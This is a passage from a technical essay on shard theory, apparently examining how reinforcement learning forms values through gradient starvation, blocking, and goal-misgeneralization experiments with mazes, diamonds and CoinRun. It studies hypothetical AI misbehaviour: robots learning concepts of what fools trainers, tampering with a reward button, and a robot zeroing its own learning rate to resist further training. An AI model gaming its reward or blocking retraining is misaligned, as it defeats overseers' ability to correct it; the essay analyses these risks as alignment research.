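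Another participant found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict how a reward will change it should also be able to predict the reward. The participant was confident that EfficientZero, a system that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would get the blueberry. Someone else replied in Turner's defence that such an agent still chooses using a learned value function, an estimate of how good each situation is, which may differ from the reward. For example, a chess program searches positions that look promising long before it finds a checkmate.

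The answer depends on what the planner maximises. A planner that ranks outcomes by predicted reward gives the blueberry 100 and the raspberry 1, so it enters the maze on its first try. If it instead ranks them by values learned only from raspberries, it may assign the blueberry no value. EfficientZero's plans also train its value function, so a high predicted reward would soon raise the value it assigns to the maze. Turner's agent is possible, but it has to be good at predicting changes to its values while ignoring the reward that causes them when it plans.

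Learned value functions also matter in systems that don't plan. Some algorithms use one to estimate how good each available action would be, then make the action with the highest estimate more likely, even if the system has never taken it. The estimate is based on similar experiences, so it may be wrong, but it can lead the system to try an action for the first time.

It may also be hard to tell from the training algorithm whether a system plans. *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that training without a model of the world can still produce a network that plans for reward, and that training with such a model can produce one that doesn't. Turner's narrower claim about model-free policy gradients therefore has a gap, since this kind of training might produce the planner his argument leaves out. Training would have to build that planner from actions the system took, but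 a planner that helps with ordinary tasks could be used many times before it ever considered its reward.

### Making diamonds

Turner expected that a robot with a drive to acquire diamonds would also make them, but Wentworth doubted this because the robot earns reward only for being near diamonds. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner expects the diamond-shard to contain several narrower influences, for acquiring diamonds, being near them, seeing them and producing them. The influence for producing diamonds becomes active when the robot has the right materials and technology. The robot can develop this influence without any reward for making diamonds if it learns to value having more of them and can plan, because making diamonds is then another way to get them, like walking through a maze.

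Several learned values would earn the same rewards because each would have made the robot walk up to every diamond in early training. These values would lead to different behavior if the robot were next to a diamond and a machine that could make ten more. A robot that values being near a diamond would gain nothing by using the machine. One that values owning diamonds would use the machine and keep the results. One that values the existence of diamonds would use the machine even if it had to leave the diamonds behind.

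Turner's plan includes one exercise that separates some of these values. Trainers offer the robot a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They reward the gamble and penalise the safe choice. A robot that only wants to be near a diamond should prefer the safe choice, which always gives it one. A robot that wants as many as possible should gamble, because it expects 2.5 diamonds instead of 2. The training therefore favours a robot that cares about the number of diamonds, which makes producing them more attractive to it. The exercise doesn't separate wanting to own diamonds from wanting them to exist, and Turner notes that it may also make the robot care a little more about reward.

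The narrower influences can also conflict. Turner imagines a robot that stops to look at some nearby diamonds and misses a brief opportunity to acquire 100 others. He expects a robot that can think about its own values to notice such losses and change itself to pursue those values more consistently. The strongest influence would affect that change the most. If the pull towards being near diamonds were stronger than the pull towards acquiring them, the same process could produce a robot that stays beside a large diamond.

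Turner's human example is his wish to see Dyson swarms, but that concept may have received updates. If someone enjoys reading about Dyson swarms or talking about them with friends, the concept is active when reward arrives. The concept of synthetic diamonds could also be active when Turner's robot receives reward, if its pretraining data covered them and its later tasks involved them, but walking towards a stone on the floor is unlikely to activate concepts related to manufacturing.

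Soares objected in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that training only on diamonds wouldn't teach the robot to think. Once trainers add tasks that require thinking, he argued, the rewards for those tasks will also promote goals such as understanding the world or using internal memory efficiently. Turner answered that his plan already includes such tasks, among them chess and difficult mazes. His answer doesn't address the objection that these tasks would promote other goals. The trainers never set out to reward curiosity or efficient memory, but both would be active and useful in thousands of rewarded episodes. Under the single-choice formula, they are therefore much better placed to be reinforced than "make diamonds".

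### What keeps a concept in the network

Reward can change how much a concept influences behaviour, but it isn't obvious that reward keeps the concept itself in the network. Leon Lang asked Turner about a passage which said that rewards keep crediting the diamond concept. Turner replied that the policy gradient credits the circuit that recognises diamonds for the reward, and so retains the concept in the network's weights. Lang had thought the circuit would remain, independently of reward, because it helps the network predict what it observes.

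The earlier formulas support parts of both views. Reward can help shape the diamond circuit, as Turner said, but only while the circuit influences decisions. Once the robot approaches diamonds almost every time, the updates become tiny, so reward does little to maintain the circuit in the situations where the robot uses it most.

Prediction has no such limit, because the robot still has to predict a diamond that it is certain to approach. Lang's explanation therefore seems to account better for why the concept survives, while reward is needed to explain why the robot acts on it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by continuing the prediction training and penalising the robot for approaching diamonds. If Lang is right, the robot would stop approaching them but still recognise them.

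His explanation offers only limited reassurance about Turner's plan, because prediction preserves rival concepts too. A robot that is often around trainers can predict more of what it sees if it represents what they notice, when they get distracted and which fakes fool them. These concepts can all stay in the network without any reward, and each can gain influence as soon as acting on it starts to earn reward.

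## Do values learned early use up the signal for later ones?

By the time acting on a concept starts to earn reward, another concept may already be producing the rewarded action. The policy then takes that action with probability $p$ close to 1, so $p(1-p)$ is small and the later concept gets only small updates.

Turner used this effect, gradient starvation, to argue that a robot that learns to value diamonds early might never come to value its reward. The same effect could also work against his plan, because a robot that first learns to approach shiny things might never come to value diamonds in particular.

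### A concept that arrives second

Suppose the training room contains only diamonds, and "shiny" already has a pull of 4. The robot approaches with probability $p = \sigma(4) \approx 0.982$, so $p(1-p)$ is about 0.018. If the robot now starts to recognise diamonds as well, "diamond" is active in exactly the same episodes as "shiny", but its update is 14 times smaller than it would have been at $p = 0.5$.

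The slowdown worsens as training continues because both pulls keep growing and the robot becomes even more certain. The table shows roughly how many episodes "diamond" needs if approaching earns 1, staying put earns 0, and the trainers multiply each expected update by 0.1.

| Pull gained by "diamond" | Episodes if it is the only concept | Episodes if "shiny" already has a pull of 4 |
|---|---|---|
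| 0.5 | 20 | 480 |
| 1 | 44 | 1,760 |
| 2 | 113 | 14,700 |

Starvation slows the growth of "diamond" but doesn't stop it. However, "shiny" gets the same updates, so by the time "diamond" has a pull of 1, "shiny" has a pull of 5. At that point, the robot would approach a dull diamond 73% of the time and a shiny piece of glass 99% of the time.

In a deep network, a late concept has a further handicap, because reward does little to refine a concept that has almost no pull.

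### Blocking in animals

Psychologists knew of a similar effect in animals long before anyone described it in neural networks. A rat first learns that a noise comes just before a shock. Experimenters then present a light together with the noise before each shock. When the light later appears alone, the rat shows little fear of it. Rats that experience the noise and the light together from the start are more afraid of the light. Psychologists call this effect blocking, because learning about the noise first blocks learning about the light.

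Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that explains it:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big).$$

Here $V_i$ is how strongly the animal associates cue $i$ with the shock, $\alpha_i$ is how noticeable the cue is, $\beta$ is a learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the total association the shock can support. All the cues present share one prediction error, the part in brackets. If $\lambda = 1$ and the noise's association has already reached 0.98, the light's first update is 50 times smaller than it would have been before any training.

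The rule and a policy gradient respond differently to a larger outcome. If the experimenters double the shock when they add the light, so that $\lambda$ rises to 2, the error rises from 0.02 to 1.02 and the light gains strength quickly. But if Turner's trainers double the reward when the robot starts to recognise diamonds, this only doubles an update that was already 14 times too small.

### Frequent features and strong features

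Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a small network that learns to sort examples into two classes. Every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction $q$ of them also contain a rare feature. Neither feature appears in the other class, so finding either one in an example is enough to identify its class.

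Training stops when the network assigns at least probability $c$ to the right answer for every example of the class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that, under fairly strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, the network's confidence in an example containing only the rare feature is then at most

$$\sigma\Big(q\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\Big).$$

Only a fraction $q$ of the examples update the rare feature, and the common feature is also present in those examples and has already reduced their error. The rare feature's pull therefore never exceeds $q$ times that of the common feature. If training stops at 99.99% confidence, the common feature has a pull of about 9.2. A feature present in a tenth of the examples then has a pull of at most 0.92, which by itself gives 72% confidence. One present in a hundredth gives at most 52%, close to the 50% of a random guess.

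Rarity alone doesn't produce this result. If the rare feature sometimes appeared without the common one, the network's predictions on those examples would stay uncertain, and training would have to continue until the network learned the rare feature too.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs, brightening the dogs and darkening the cats. A standard deep network learned to classify the altered pictures perfectly, including ones it had not seen before, but classified only 43.2% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. They concluded that brightness had starved all the other features of training signal. Unlike whiskers, brightness is present in every picture, but it is also much easier to detect, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from frequency.

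Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) studied the strength of features instead in *Gradient Starvation*. They trained a network to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When the groups' horizontal ranges overlapped slightly, the network used both horizontal and vertical position and drew a curved boundary. When a small shift left a narrow gap between the groups, horizontal position alone was enough to separate them, and the network ignored vertical position. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting changed this.

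Their main theorem covers two features that occur together in some examples. Making the stronger feature even stronger makes the fully trained network respond less to the weaker one. The theorem assumes two classes, the usual classification loss, a penalty on large weights, and a network whose output changes almost linearly with its weights.

They illustrate the danger with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can get every answer right by following the arrows, and once it does, training no longer pushes it to learn chess, even though the book still contains everything needed to learn the game.

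Trainers can reduce starvation. In one experiment, a network had to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A digit's colour agreed with its label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network relied on colour and scored 23.7% on the test. When Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, the score rose to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network that saw only grey digits. The new penalty limited the network's response to colour, which let it learn more from the digits' shapes. The network still learned colour, and the researchers used the test conditions to choose the size of the penalty, so trainers who don't know which feature is misleading might get worse results.

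### Mistakes that reward is slow to correct

In both studies, the trainers give the network the right answer. If the network assigns 98.2% probability to a wrong answer, its error is 0.98, and any feature that points to the right answer gets a large update. Supervised training therefore leaves little signal for late features mainly on examples the network already gets right using early ones.

A policy gradient doesn't make this distinction. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.018 when the robot gives an action a probability of 98.2%, whether the action is right or wrong. With a reward difference of 1, the expected correction for a confident mistake is about 56 times smaller than in supervised training. Starvation can therefore preserve an early concept's mistakes as well as its successes. This is a problem for Wheaton's argument that training can correct a proxy in the episodes where it and the intended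 goal require different actions. Those episodes do push the policy in the right direction, but only slowly once it is confident.

Some training methods soften the effect. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, usually also divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every reward is 0 or 1 and the group is large, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the expected update becomes

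$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

At $p = 0.982$ this is about 0.13, compared with 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, so the late concept's update is about 4 times smaller instead of 14. Small groups gain less because their attempts often all succeed, which leaves nothing to compare. With eight attempts, this happens about 86% of the time. When those groups are included, the update is about 10 times smaller.

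Starvation also depends on the early concept being active. Suppose "diamond" has a pull of 4, and the robot then learns to tell real diamonds from glass fakes that still fool its trainers. "Diamond" is now inactive when the robot faces a fake. If no other concept has any pull, the robot is back at $p = 0.5$, and "looks like a diamond" gets a full-sized update. In 1,000 episodes with 500 diamonds and 50 fakes, the diamonds contribute about 0.009 to the average update for "looks like a diamond", while the fakes contribute 0.0125, even though there are only a tenth as many.

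### Turner's argument from timing

Turner was replying to Demski's claim that no feedback can count against an accurate model of the process that produces it. Suppose the robot's first values form around making diamonds, before it knows about its training. By the time it learns how its rewards come about, it is already doing what earns them, so a motive concerned with the training process might get almost no updates. Turner said this wasn't a rock-solid rebuttal.

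The plan in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* meets this condition because its early trials take place before the robot knows about its training or has learned to connect its thoughts from one moment to the next. Another supporter of shard theory similarly doubted that a single weight for caring about reward would escape starvation by the shallower proxies the network had learned earlier.

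Turner's argument is strongest when the new motive would lead the robot to do what it would do anyway, and weaker when the motive would lead it to something much more rewarding. Suppose the robot can fetch a diamond for a reward of 1 or tamper with its reward button for a reward of 10, and it fetches the diamond 98.2% of the time. The expected update towards tampering is $0.018 \times 9$, or about 0.16. A new concept that earned a reward of 1 would get 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, so the extra reward makes up for most of the lost signal. However, the robot has to tamper at least once before the larger reward can affect its training, and a robot that values diamonds may avoid tampering for the reasons Turner gave earlier.

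### Does near-linear training make order irrelevant?

Demski disagreed, though with low confidence, drawing on the theory of very wide neural networks. With suitable starting weights, training such a network moves each weight so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The network uses features available from the start rather than building new ones, which Demski compared to having all the hypotheses around at the beginning. In that case, he thought, a piece of training data would push the network in much the same direction whether it came early or late. He added that this was plausibly truer of language models than of reinforcement learning.

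His argument doesn't rule out starvation. Each update multiplies how wrong or undecided the output is by how much the output responds to each weight. Near-linear training keeps that response nearly constant, but updates still shrink as the network becomes more certain. The formula for a single choice is linear in the pulls. If "shiny" and "diamond" both start at zero and grow together, each has a pull of 2.5 when the total reaches 5. If "shiny" reaches 4 before "diamond" starts to grow, they end at 4.5 and 0.5. The theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues also assumes near-linear training.

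But their theorem also gives Demski some support. It describes the end of training. For a linear model with a penalty on large weights, the loss they study has only one minimum, so training that runs long enough reaches it whichever feature the model learned first. At that minimum, strong features starve weak ones, and learning a feature early gives it no lasting advantage.

Something similar can happen under reward. Suppose the trainers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. When "shiny" and "diamond" are always active together, reward changes both pulls by the same amount, so only the decay affects the gap between them. If each episode removes 0.01% of every pull, a gap of 4 falls to about 1.5 after 10,000 episodes. Without weight decay, the gap stays at 4. So how long an early advantage lasts may depend on a setting that trainers usually choose for other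 reasons.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) found that many kinds of network learn in stages in supervised training if they start with very small weights. The error stays flat, then drops suddenly when the network begins to use one more unit, such as an image filter, and the cycle repeats. The same kinds of network can learn smoothly if they start with different weights.

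In the linear networks Zhang and colleagues analysed, a pattern twice as closely related to the right answers as another grows at twice the exponential rate. If the weights start at about 0.001, the stronger pattern reaches full size when the weaker one is still at about 0.03. This gives us a reason to expect networks to learn patterns in a definite order. Zhang and colleagues don't show that the weaker pattern never catches up, because a pattern that reduces the remaining error still grows later.

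Turner's account fits staged learning better, because his robot only gradually becomes able to understand its training and so learns that concept late. Demski's account fits a large network whose weights move only slightly during a short period of further training. But such a network may already know about training from its earlier data, in which case the motive Turner hopes to deprive of signal doesn't arrive late.

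Turner thought the near-linear picture proved too much. If a robot that valued diamonds discovered its training process and set its own learning rate to zero before the next update, no later reward could change it. The robot would preserve its early values by interfering with training, not through starvation. Demski's claim was about the effect of updates that do take place.

Demski thought it unlikely that the order in which values are learned was the main reason the systems of the time didn't usually seize control of their rewards. But he agreed that the effects of order were worth studying, and that it might help to fix certain values in a system before it is sophisticated enough to simulate its own training. He could imagine fairly simple theoretical tools for this, which wouldn't be much use, but had some trouble imagining powerful ones.

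### An experiment with mazes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how earlier training affects what a system later pursues. They placed agents in randomly generated mazes on an 8-by-8 grid, each containing a goal object such as a red cross. An agent saw the maze as a small colour image and moved one square at a time. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step that didn't reach it gave a reward of −0.1. The episode ended when the agent reached the goal or after 200 steps.

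The goals came in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each combination, starting from random weights. They then trained copies of each agent in a second stage on each of eight red or black goals, producing another 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps and used PPO, a common policy gradient method. For their later analysis, they trained 190 more agents on sequences that included a distractor, a second object in the maze that did not affect the reward.

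To find out which goals the agents had learned, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never been a goal. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, so they might have behaved erratically.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in a chess rating system, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

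The agents' preferences depended partly on which features were easy to detect. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had a much weaker preference for diamonds. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which is a known tendency of this kind of network. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the maze walls were also black.

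An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamond shapes after the second stage. Without a distractor, the second stage contained nothing blue or diamond-shaped, so those features were inactive and reward would have done little to change their influence on the agent. This can explain why the preferences lasted without appealing to starvation.

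Starvation better explains a different result. When Brown and Young trained an agent on red diamonds and then on red crosses, the second stage mostly strengthened its preference for red. The agent valued crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses did. Across the agents trained in two stages, a new feature gained less value whenever the old and new goals had their other feature in common. Some agents also earned high rewards as soon as the second stage began, because they already tended to pursue a feature of the new goal.

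Brown and Young note that their results are also consistent with loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new as training goes on. But loss of plasticity should also have weakened the new values of agents whose two goals had nothing in common. The difference between these agents and those whose goals shared a feature points to starvation.

### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

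Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences without looking inside the networks. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights of an agent with 10 numbers, one for each colour or shape. It simulates how reward would change those numbers and adds up the resulting values of an object's features. In a simplified version without interactions between features, each feature of the goal gets an update proportional to

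$$(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p),$$

where $v$ is the total value of the goal and $p = \sigma(v)$. The constant $\tau$ is the weight on a bonus for staying unpredictable. Because of this bonus, learning stops when $v$ reaches $1/\tau$, much as it stops in Rescorla and Wagner's rule when the cues together reach $\lambda$.

The fitted value of $\tau$ is 0.698, so learning stops at a total value of about 1.43. If all features are equally noticeable and start at zero, the final values are easy to work out.

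| Training | Red | Diamond shape | Cross shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross only | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

When the red-diamond agent meets its first red cross, "red" already supplies 0.72 of the 1.43. The two features share the rest, so "cross" gains half of what it would have gained alone. The agent ends up valuing diamond shapes more than crosses, although crosses were its most recent goal. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, its features would have supplied none of the red cross's value, and all four features would have ended at 0.72 in either order. In the real agents, too, order had a clear effect when the two goals shared a feature and no strong effect when they didn't.

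Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 constants to all 298 agents and compared their method with simpler alternatives. One uses only the last stage of training, and another treats both stages as simultaneous. The middle columns of the table show the average mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | Mismatch for held-out agents | Mismatch for two-stage agents after fitting to single-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
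|---|---|---|---|
| latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| both stages at once | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The last column shows results from fitting the methods to all the agents, again leaving out near-ties. When Brown and Young ignored the episodes in which an agent reached neither object, the accuracy of their own method fell to 79.0%. Even so, the method did well on two-stage agents after learning only from single-stage ones, which suggests that it captures part of how the agents acquire their preferences.

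Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages barely affects them. This result is closer to Demski's view than the individual examples are. An agent's earlier goals strongly affected what it pursued later, but for most agents it mattered little which goal came first. Order mattered little partly because the two goals had no feature in common in half of the 96 two-stage sequences without distractors, so starvation could have little effect there.

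These agents differ greatly from a system that might come to value its reward. They could see colours and shapes from the first episode, whereas Turner's argument concerns a concept that appears only once the system is more capable. No agent knew that it was in training or could earn more by exploiting a mistake in its rewards. Brown and Young also trained only one agent on each sequence, used one kind of network and one algorithm, and never trained beyond two stages. They say much longer training might weaken the influence of earlier values.

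The second stage also didn't usually penalise the old values. A distractor could penalise them, because the update in Brown and Young's model also lowers the value of a distractor's features when the agent is tempted to choose it. Researchers could test Turner's argument more directly by first training agents to seek diamonds and later adding a visible cue that predicts reward slightly better than diamonds do. If starvation protects early values, agents that first see the cue late in training should follow it less than agents that see it from the start, even after the same number of episodes with it.

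## How much does a small mismatch between concept and reward matter?

Suppose the robot has both the concepts "diamond" and "looks like a diamond" from its first episode, so neither has the advantage of coming first. "Looks like a diamond" matches the reward in every episode, while "diamond" fails to match it in 2% of episodes because of fakes that fool the trainer. Wentworth and Turner both expect those episodes to have some effect, but they disagree about how quickly it accumulates.

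### Linear or exponential growth

Wentworth expected training to increase a concept's weight exponentially with the number of cases it matches, as Bayesian reasoning does for hypotheses. Each correct prediction multiplies a hypothesis's weight, so a hypothesis that gets slightly more cases right ends up with almost all the weight. Turner guessed instead that a concept's influence depends roughly linearly on the share of errors in that kind of situation.

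The table compares the two rules. Under the exponential rule, each match multiplies a concept's weight by about 1.105 (a growth rate of 0.1). Under the linear rule, each match adds a fixed amount to the weight.

| Episodes | Matches for "diamond" | Matches for the proxy | Proxy's lead, exponential rule | Proxy's lead, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 | 7.4 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |
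| 10,000 | 9,800 | 10,000 | about 5 × 10⁸ to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |

A constant error rate does more damage the longer training runs under the exponential rule, because the number of mistakes matters. Under the linear rule only the proportion matters, so a longer run adds little risk if trainers keep it low.

Turner also guessed that a concept's influence falls off exponentially with its distance from the concepts the network already has. The number of parts each goal needs would then matter a lot. If every extra part the network has to add to a concept halves its weight, a proxy that matches every reward but needs one extra part would have 0.51 times the weight of "diamond".

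Turner also objected that if the exponential rule were true, a few concepts would control most of the robot's decisions, and his story would probably fail even with perfect labels. He didn't think human values form this way either. Wentworth later agreed that exponential growth wasn't obvious.

Zhang and colleagues found that patterns in a network that starts with very small weights can grow exponentially, at rates that depend on how closely each pattern is related to the right answers. But this growth phase ends once the network gets its answers right. Suppose two concepts start at 0.001 and grow independently, one at 98% of the other's rate. When the faster one reaches 1, the slower one has reached 0.87. The 2% mismatch has produced a lead of about 15%, much closer to Turner's figure than to Wentworth's.

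### Two weights under gradient descent

A toy case shows what longer training does. Let $w_{\text{int}}$ be the pull of the intended concept, which is active in 98% of episodes, and let $w_{\text{proxy}}$ be the pull of the proxy, which is active in all of them. Both start at zero. Training minimises an exponential loss, which is a penalty of $e^{-z}$ in each episode, where $z$ is the total pull towards the rewarded action. The average loss is

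$$L = 0.98\,e^{-(w_{\text{int}}+w_{\text{proxy}})} + 0.02\,e^{-w_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

Gradient descent changes each pull in proportion to how much the change would reduce $L$. The first term pushes both pulls up equally, while the second pushes up only the proxy. Dividing one rate of change by the other gives

$$\frac{dw_{\text{proxy}}}{dw_{\text{int}}} = 1 + \frac{e^{w_{\text{int}}}}{49}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{\text{proxy}} = w_{\text{int}} + \frac{e^{w_{\text{int}}}-1}{49}.$$

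The 49 is the ratio of matched to mismatched episodes. The last column of the table is for a robot that has to choose between a rough diamond that doesn't look like one and a fake that does. Only "diamond" pulls it towards the first and only the proxy pulls it towards the second, so it picks the fake with probability $\sigma(w_{\text{proxy}} - w_{\text{int}})$.

| Intended pull | Proxy pull | Intended share of total | Updates needed at a step size of 0.1 | Chance of picking the fake |
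|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 49% | about 30 | 51% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 47% | about 2,700 | 60% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 38% | about 1 million | 95% |
| 6 | 14.2 | 30% | about 650 million | over 99.9% |

At first the proxy gains only about 2% more per update, as the linear rule predicts. But the robot soon handles real diamonds well, so those episodes stop contributing much, while the fakes still produce larger errors. When the intended pull is 3, the fakes contribute 41% as much to the updates as all the real diamonds. When it is 6, they contribute about eight times as much as the real diamonds.

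Gradient descent never erases the intended concept. The concept's pull keeps growing, though its share of the total pull falls at a slower and slower rate. The drop from 38% to 30% takes over 600 times as many updates as it took to reach 38%.

The last column is less comforting than the shares, since a concept with 38% of the total pull determines only about 5% of these choices. This happens because pulls add up while the odds of an action multiply. Wentworth likewise argued that a mix of shards does not imply a mix of behaviour.

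Rarer mistakes mainly delay the proxy's advantage over the intended concept. At a 2% mistake rate, the proxy's pull becomes twice as strong as the intended concept's after about 30 million updates. At 0.01%, this takes more than $10^{15}$ updates.

In this example, "diamond" is inactive when the robot faces a fake. A concept that opposes the rewarded action does worse. If the robot's desire for real diamonds made it avoid fakes as strongly as it approaches diamonds, the pull of "diamond" would stop growing at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 49 \approx 1.95$, while the proxy's pull would keep growing.

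A policy gradient maximises expected reward instead of minimising this exponential loss. The two behave alike once the robot nearly always takes the rewarded action, since $p(1-p)$ is then close to $e^{-z}$. They differ when the robot strongly favours the wrong action, because the exponential loss then produces a huge correction and the policy gradient produces almost none. The toy case is therefore a better model of a robot that starts undecided than of one that starts with a strong habit.

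### The limit of very long training

The general theory of this kind of training comes from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017), which studied linear models on data that some setting of the weights can classify perfectly. The loss in such a model has no lowest point, because scaling up weights that classify the data perfectly always reduces it a little further. The paper proved that the weights grow without limit while their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin solution. For a given overall size of the weights, that solution makes the model as confident as possible on the example it is least confident about.

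In the toy case, the model is least certain about the fakes, because only the proxy helps with them. If the total size of the weights is fixed, it is therefore best to put all of it into the proxy. The intended concept's share of the total goes to zero in the limit, even though its weight grows without bound. The limit is the same whether fakes make up 2% of episodes or 0.01%, which favours Wentworth's view.

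The theorem also shows that convergence to the limit is slow, which supports Turner's view. After $t$ updates, the distance from the final proportions shrinks only as $1/\log t$ for almost all datasets, and as $\log\log t/\log t$ for some exceptional ones. The toy case is an exception because the real diamonds lie exactly on the margin of the final solution but don't help determine it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes late training as increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction.

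Trainers can speed this up by increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this improves the rate to $\log t/\sqrt{t}$ for linear models with exponential loss. Ignoring constants, going from a million updates to 100 million reduces the distance from 0.072 to 0.054 with fixed steps, and from 0.014 to 0.0018 with steps that grow.

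Other common training choices change where training ends up. Soudry and colleagues note that their result is specific to plain gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, have a different bias. Weight decay keeps the pulls finite, so the intended concept keeps some of the total. The limit therefore predicts most real systems poorly, but it shows that a small error rate gives no permanent protection.

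### How many distinguishing episodes are enough?

Most experiments have tested the reverse case, in which the reward is correct and an easier concept sometimes fails to match it. They still measure how many episodes must distinguish two concepts before the system adopts the one that better matches the reward.

The CoinRun experiment that Hubinger described comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and randomizing it in more levels helped further.

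An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end missed fewer coins than in this baseline, so it may have been weakly pursuing the coin itself. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found a similarly small difference. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, against a baseline of 55.50%, but the paper points out that the agent might have just been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

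The placement of the coins matters as well as how often they move. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found a more persistent proxy in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's exact position.

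*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of much smaller shares. It used three grid worlds, each with a true goal that earned the reward and a proxy that usually led to the same behaviour. The share of training levels that distinguished the two ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The main measure was the agents' performance on distinguishing levels.

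| Grid world | True goal | Proxy | Share at which standard training learned the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy on the others. Much longer training helped slightly in the dish maze. The change was more gradual in the corner maze, where agents trained on larger shares could find the cheese in more of its possible positions.

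Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen. If every level offers a total reward between 0 and 1 and 1% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce such an agent. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether it happens depends on which goal is easier to learn.

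The results partly support Turner's argument and partly weaken it. If a correct reward can fail to replace "reach the corner" with "reach the cheese" at a share of 1%, then a similar share of convincing fakes may fail to replace "diamond" with "looks like a diamond", provided that "diamond" is already ahead. By the same reasoning, if "shiny" gets ahead first, a few well-chosen sapphires may not replace it. There is also no single threshold to aim for, since 2% made a large difference in CoinRun and 1% was too little in two of the three grid worlds.

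### Searching for the episodes that matter

Trainers can seek out distinguishing levels instead of waiting for them to turn up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that choose levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best policy's reward on that level. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so these methods show it more levels of that kind. They proved that under ideal conditions, if a policy's highest regret on any level is within a small amount of the lowest achievable, its reward is also within that amount of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

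In practice, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal in the corner maze at a share of 1%, where standard training failed. The strongest method stored high-regret levels, made small edits to them, and used the exact best score for each level. It succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero. When it instead estimated the best score from experience, it did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests world, because the agent seldom earned a high score there by chance.

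This remedy works only if the reward is correct in the rare levels, an assumption Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. It could backfire with Wentworth's fakes. A robot that wants only real diamonds passes up a reward whenever it ignores a fake, so it has high regret in those episodes. The method would then select more of those episodes, and a 2% labelling error could grow to affect a much larger share of the training data.

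### Small errors in the reward and large errors in the outcome

So far, the size of a mismatch has meant the share of episodes in which the concept and the reward disagree. A reward can also be slightly wrong everywhere, for instance by giving some credit for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) built a simple example in which a slight error of this kind leads to the worst possible result.

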